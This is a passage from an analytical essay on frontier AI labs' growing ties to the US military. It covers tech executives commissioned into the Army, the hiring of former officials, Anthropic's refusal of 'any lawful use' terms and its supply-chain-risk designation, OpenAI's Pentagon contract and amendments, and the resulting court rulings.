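People also moved from the labs towards the military. On June 13, 2025, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, its former research chief; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; and Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as part-time senior advisers. An Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that they would help with broad questions such as how to recruit and train people with technical skills.

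Weil, Bosworth and Sankar kept their company jobs, and the Army did not require the new officers to recuse themselves from their companies' business with the Pentagon. Army spokesman Steve Warren said "they're not making acquisition decisions, they're not senior decision-makers", according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). He said the Army had no interest in favouring a company. On July 1 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate possible conflicts of interest, MeriTalk reported.

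Warren's answer, recusal, would keep the officers out of discussions directly involving their employers, but it would solve only part of the problem. An adviser who never chooses a supplier can still learn what the Army plans to buy, and can steer its plans towards the kind of product his company sells. He can also keep learning for as long as he serves, whereas a former official's knowledge slowly goes out of date.

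The commissions are unlikely to explain OpenAI's award. The Pentagon announced it three days after Weil took his oath, too soon for his advice to have shaped it, and CDAO, which made the award, is not part of the Army.

The Army nevertheless judged the unit a success. In June 2026 it commissioned three more executives, bringing the total to seven, according to The Next Web. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll led the ceremony, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026).

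### Driscoll joins OpenAI

Less than five months later, on November 2, 2026, OpenAI hired Driscoll as senior counselor for national security modernization, a new position. He had left the Pentagon that September after reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. OpenAI said he would advise on how AI could strengthen national security and cybersecurity, with a particular focus on US allies, and help its own teams understand what national security institutions need.

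Gwanhoo Lee, who studies information technology at American University, saw a possible conflict of interest in OpenAI's hiring of Driscoll, the former Army Secretary. He said OpenAI was continuing a "trend" of hiring significant officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with agencies (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Driscoll said he was joining to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly.

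The two accounts are compatible, because someone who explains armies' needs to OpenAI's staff also helps it design products that armies will buy. As secretary, Driscoll pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, a policy that suits OpenAI. Like Chhabra at Anthropic, he may simply have joined a company that shared his views. Rogelberg does not report that Driscoll favoured OpenAI while in office.

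The cooling-off rules restrict lobbying of the US government, not sales to other countries. Much of the work with allies that OpenAI describes would therefore fall outside the rules.

Driscoll's hiring raises a more serious concern than most of the earlier ones. He ran a military service and joined a company selling to the Pentagon about two months after leaving. Mulligan came to OpenAI from the Army secretary's staff in 2024, when the company had only just dropped its ban on military work, but by the time Driscoll left office, an official with his views on commercial software could see frontier labs as possible future employers.

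## Arguments for and against closer ties, and the test of 2026

The case for hiring people like Driscoll depends on the broader claim that frontier labs and national-security agencies should work closely together. Supporters mostly cite competition with China. They also argue that a lab that works with the military can limit how it uses the lab's models, an argument the Pentagon tested in 2026.

### The lead over China

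Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the China argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI to bring a large military advantage, and fears that authoritarian governments would use it to entrench themselves. He wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead, keep advanced chips from its rivals and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee in 2025, Amodei again said that global security required democracies to keep their lead.

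Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a two-year lead could spend months making a dangerous system safe and stay ahead, which a two-month lead probably wouldn't allow. He also thought the labs' security was so poor that China could erase the lead through theft, which is a reason to hire people from the intelligence agencies.

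Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang disputed part of this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if the United States raced towards overwhelming superiority, China would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking it or even attacking its data centres, so a state-led race could cause the conflict it was meant to win. But they also wanted the US military to adopt AI, so their objection was to a bid for dominance rather than to selling software to the Pentagon.

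Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes that whoever leads will use the lead to improve safety. The OpenAI executives who ignored security warnings to release models on time were under pressure from Google and Anthropic, and a longer American lead over China would not have relieved that pressure.

Emile Ayoub, of the Brennan Center for Justice, objects that companies use national security to present regulation as a threat. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. Some rules may slow American companies down. But Anthropic also makes the argument about competition with China and still supports more regulation, so one can accept the argument without opposing rules.

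### Careful suppliers and unreliable models

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI argued that careful companies should supply the US military, which needs strong models because its adversaries are adopting them. OpenAI said that other labs had weakened their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, while it would keep its safety systems running and send engineers with security clearances.

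Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker doubt that any supplier could be careful enough. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), they argued that commercial language models are unsuited to intelligence and targeting because they make errors, can be tampered with and contain personal data that can be used for surveillance. They wanted the military to keep its systems separate from commercial models.

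Models have improved greatly since then, and summarising a report is less risky than choosing a target. Yet Amodei agreed with part of the criticism in February 2026, when he said that frontier models were still not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, even though he had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still using Claude extensively in the war with Iran, and that some officials credited Anthropic with much of a 6-to-12-month US lead over China in defence AI. This shows how much the military valued the model, but not how often the model was wrong, which outsiders can't check because of secrecy.

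Some of that secrecy lifted in September 2026, when The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the four labs' Pentagon contracts through a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) quotes Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, as saying the pages showed engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. OpenAI presents its engineers as a safeguard. Engineers could both work closely with the Pentagon and act as a safeguard, since someone who helps build a targeting tool is well placed to notice when it goes wrong.

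### Surveillance and who decides

AI makes it much easier to combine a person's location, purchases and searches into a detailed picture of their life. Amodei has said that the law has not caught up with this. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology explained in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) that US agencies may lawfully buy such data from brokers and that no law stops them from using AI to analyse it.

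The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of spying on Americans, and that a private company should not dictate national security policy. The second point is serious because nobody elected Amodei, and a company that can veto military decisions has power that critics of the labs usually oppose. But a supplier that declines to sell a service leaves the government free to buy it elsewhere. Congress could settle the matter by regulating purchased data. Until it does, "lawful use" permits much of what worries Amodei.

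### Anthropic refuses

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, traces the dispute to January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

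The military raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 made matters worse. The media reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

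Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Officials threatened both to force Anthropic to hand over its technology and to blacklist the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was indispensable and the second that it was dangerous.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. At 5:14 p.m., 13 minutes after the deadline, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a supplier's products in defence work.

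He also tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Those contractors include Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called this restriction "flatly illegal" in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

Anthropic's connections did not prevent any of this. It had Tarun Chhabra on its staff, Fontaine among its trustees and a former acting defence secretary on its advisory council. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that, at OpenAI's staff meeting, either Baker or Mulligan blamed Amodei for offending the Pentagon's leaders, partly through his blog posts. That explanation came from a competitor, but it fits the hostility of a Pentagon official who accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas".

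The two sides were still close to agreement. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed that "we are very close here". Many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei also thought a deal had been within reach and pressed him to revive the talks, according to Axios. Michael's email makes more sense if his real concern was who controlled Claude's use, because he would have had little reason to want a deal if he thought Claude was dangerous in itself.

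### OpenAI signs

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours. According to a New York Times account quoted in thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, OpenAI and Michael had already reached a framework before Anthropic's deadline passed.

The Pentagon reportedly contacted Joseph Larson. He was an obvious person to call because, according to his biography from CSIS, a Washington think tank, he had once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme.

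His contacts may well have sped up the deal, but they are less likely to have caused it, because the Pentagon urgently needed another supplier and OpenAI already had a contract. Michael also brought in xAI and was trying to add Google. "I want all of them," he said, according to Fortune (2026), and he wanted to give them identical terms.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) treated the agreement as a revision of the 2025 contract, which already had a ceiling of $200 million. The reported value of up to $200 million is therefore not evidence of that much new money, and OpenAI's published account of the deal gives no price.

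OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores, but the published wording is weaker than this statement suggests.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Government use, with two contractual bans | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as existing law defines it |
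| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | Contract terms and Claude's training | OpenAI's safety systems, cloud-only use, cleared staff and a right to terminate |

OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. If the Pentagon dropped that requirement, the clause would no longer apply. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not matter. Jain saw nothing in the published terms to prevent such changes.

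The wording only partly supports OpenAI. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, January 25, 2023, which may mean that version applies even if the directive later changes. But the surveillance clause also relies on "applicable" directives without giving dates.

OpenAI's technical limits may do more. The company would run its models only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field, and it argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board. This makes such weapons harder to build, but a cloud model could still recommend targets to an officer who approves them too quickly.

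### Protest and an amendment

Before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to join Anthropic in refusing. After OpenAI signed the agreement, its current and former employees criticised the deal on social media, and many users uninstalled ChatGPT. According to The Information, Sam Altman, Mulligan and Boaz Barak, an AI safety researcher, tried to calm staff by explaining the deal in more detail.

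Barak's involvement mattered because employees worried about safety had less reason to trust a former Pentagon official on the subject. Mulligan's knowledge was useful too. She told a colleague that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most intelligence gathering. Jain said this exclusion would narrow the problem but not solve it, because military bodies operating under Title 10 can also analyse data about Americans.

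On March 2, OpenAI published an amendment that bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate tracking" with personal data bought from brokers. This answered Jain's main objection. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026), the original contract mentioned only "private information", which could have left purchased location and browsing records available.

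The amendment still leaves room for agencies to use data they collect by accident. Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, had argued that the contract allowed domestic surveillance because it accepted Executive Order 12333. Under that order, agencies gathering communications abroad can pick up Americans' messages incidentally. A ban on "intentional" surveillance does not clearly stop them from using those messages. OpenAI said the Pentagon had promised that the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement, but the two clauses OpenAI published do not include that promise.

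Altman admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He said he had been trying to calm the dispute, and he asked the Pentagon to offer Anthropic the same terms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI might have made things worse by giving Hegseth a green light. The sequence of events partly supports this view, because the Pentagon would have had more reason to extend the deadline if it had no replacement for Anthropic in sight.

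Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned days after the amendment. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation. Altman had meanwhile told employees that they did not "get to weigh in" on the military's operational decisions, according to International Business Times UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems*.

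The amendment is the clearest case of a lab winning a stricter limit after signing. But OpenAI won it after a public backlash over terms that its negotiators had been ready to accept, with several former officials to advise them. Private influence might eventually have produced the same result, but it had not by the time OpenAI signed.

### A dispute over refusals

OpenAI's best argument that it can enforce limits is that it controls its safety systems. Altman told staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

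*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) raised doubts about this. The Pentagon had released a contract document asking for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which both sides signed on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had accepted the document's contents.

OpenAI said the text was an earlier draft and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase at the company's request. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers carried a draft marking.

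The signed version would settle the question. If OpenAI is right, it resisted pressure in private, as supporters of closer ties say insiders can. Even then, the request shows that the Pentagon saw refusals as a defect to reduce.

### The courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on March 26 and set it aside on August 27. She ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026).

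The other designation rests on a broader 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that in April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1.

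Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a supplier can be a risk without having bad motives, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would change Claude to stop it doing work the department considered necessary. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. He also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

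Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning applies to OpenAI, which kept "full discretion" over its safety systems and can update them while the Pentagon is using its models. Katsas found much the same power dangerous when Anthropic held it. OpenAI has accepted "all lawful purposes", but if it blocked a use that the Pentagon considered lawful, the government could use the ruling as a strong threat against it.

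On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, November 20, 2026). For now the designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

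### The Pentagon replaces Claude

On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven had moved months earlier. Some users of Larson's old programme were by then trying models from Larson's new employer, and Michael said they preferred ChatGPT to Claude.

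Michael had an interest in saying so. One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed restrictions on those systems, such as the lack of tools for building agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

Anthropic kept its two limits on Claude but lost its Pentagon business, and it did not get the Pentagon to accept those limits for military AI in general. Its bargaining power had come largely from being the only large commercial lab approved for classified work. Michael now calls the Pentagon's dependence on one lab a mistake. With several labs on the same terms, the Pentagon could drop the next one that refused much more easily.
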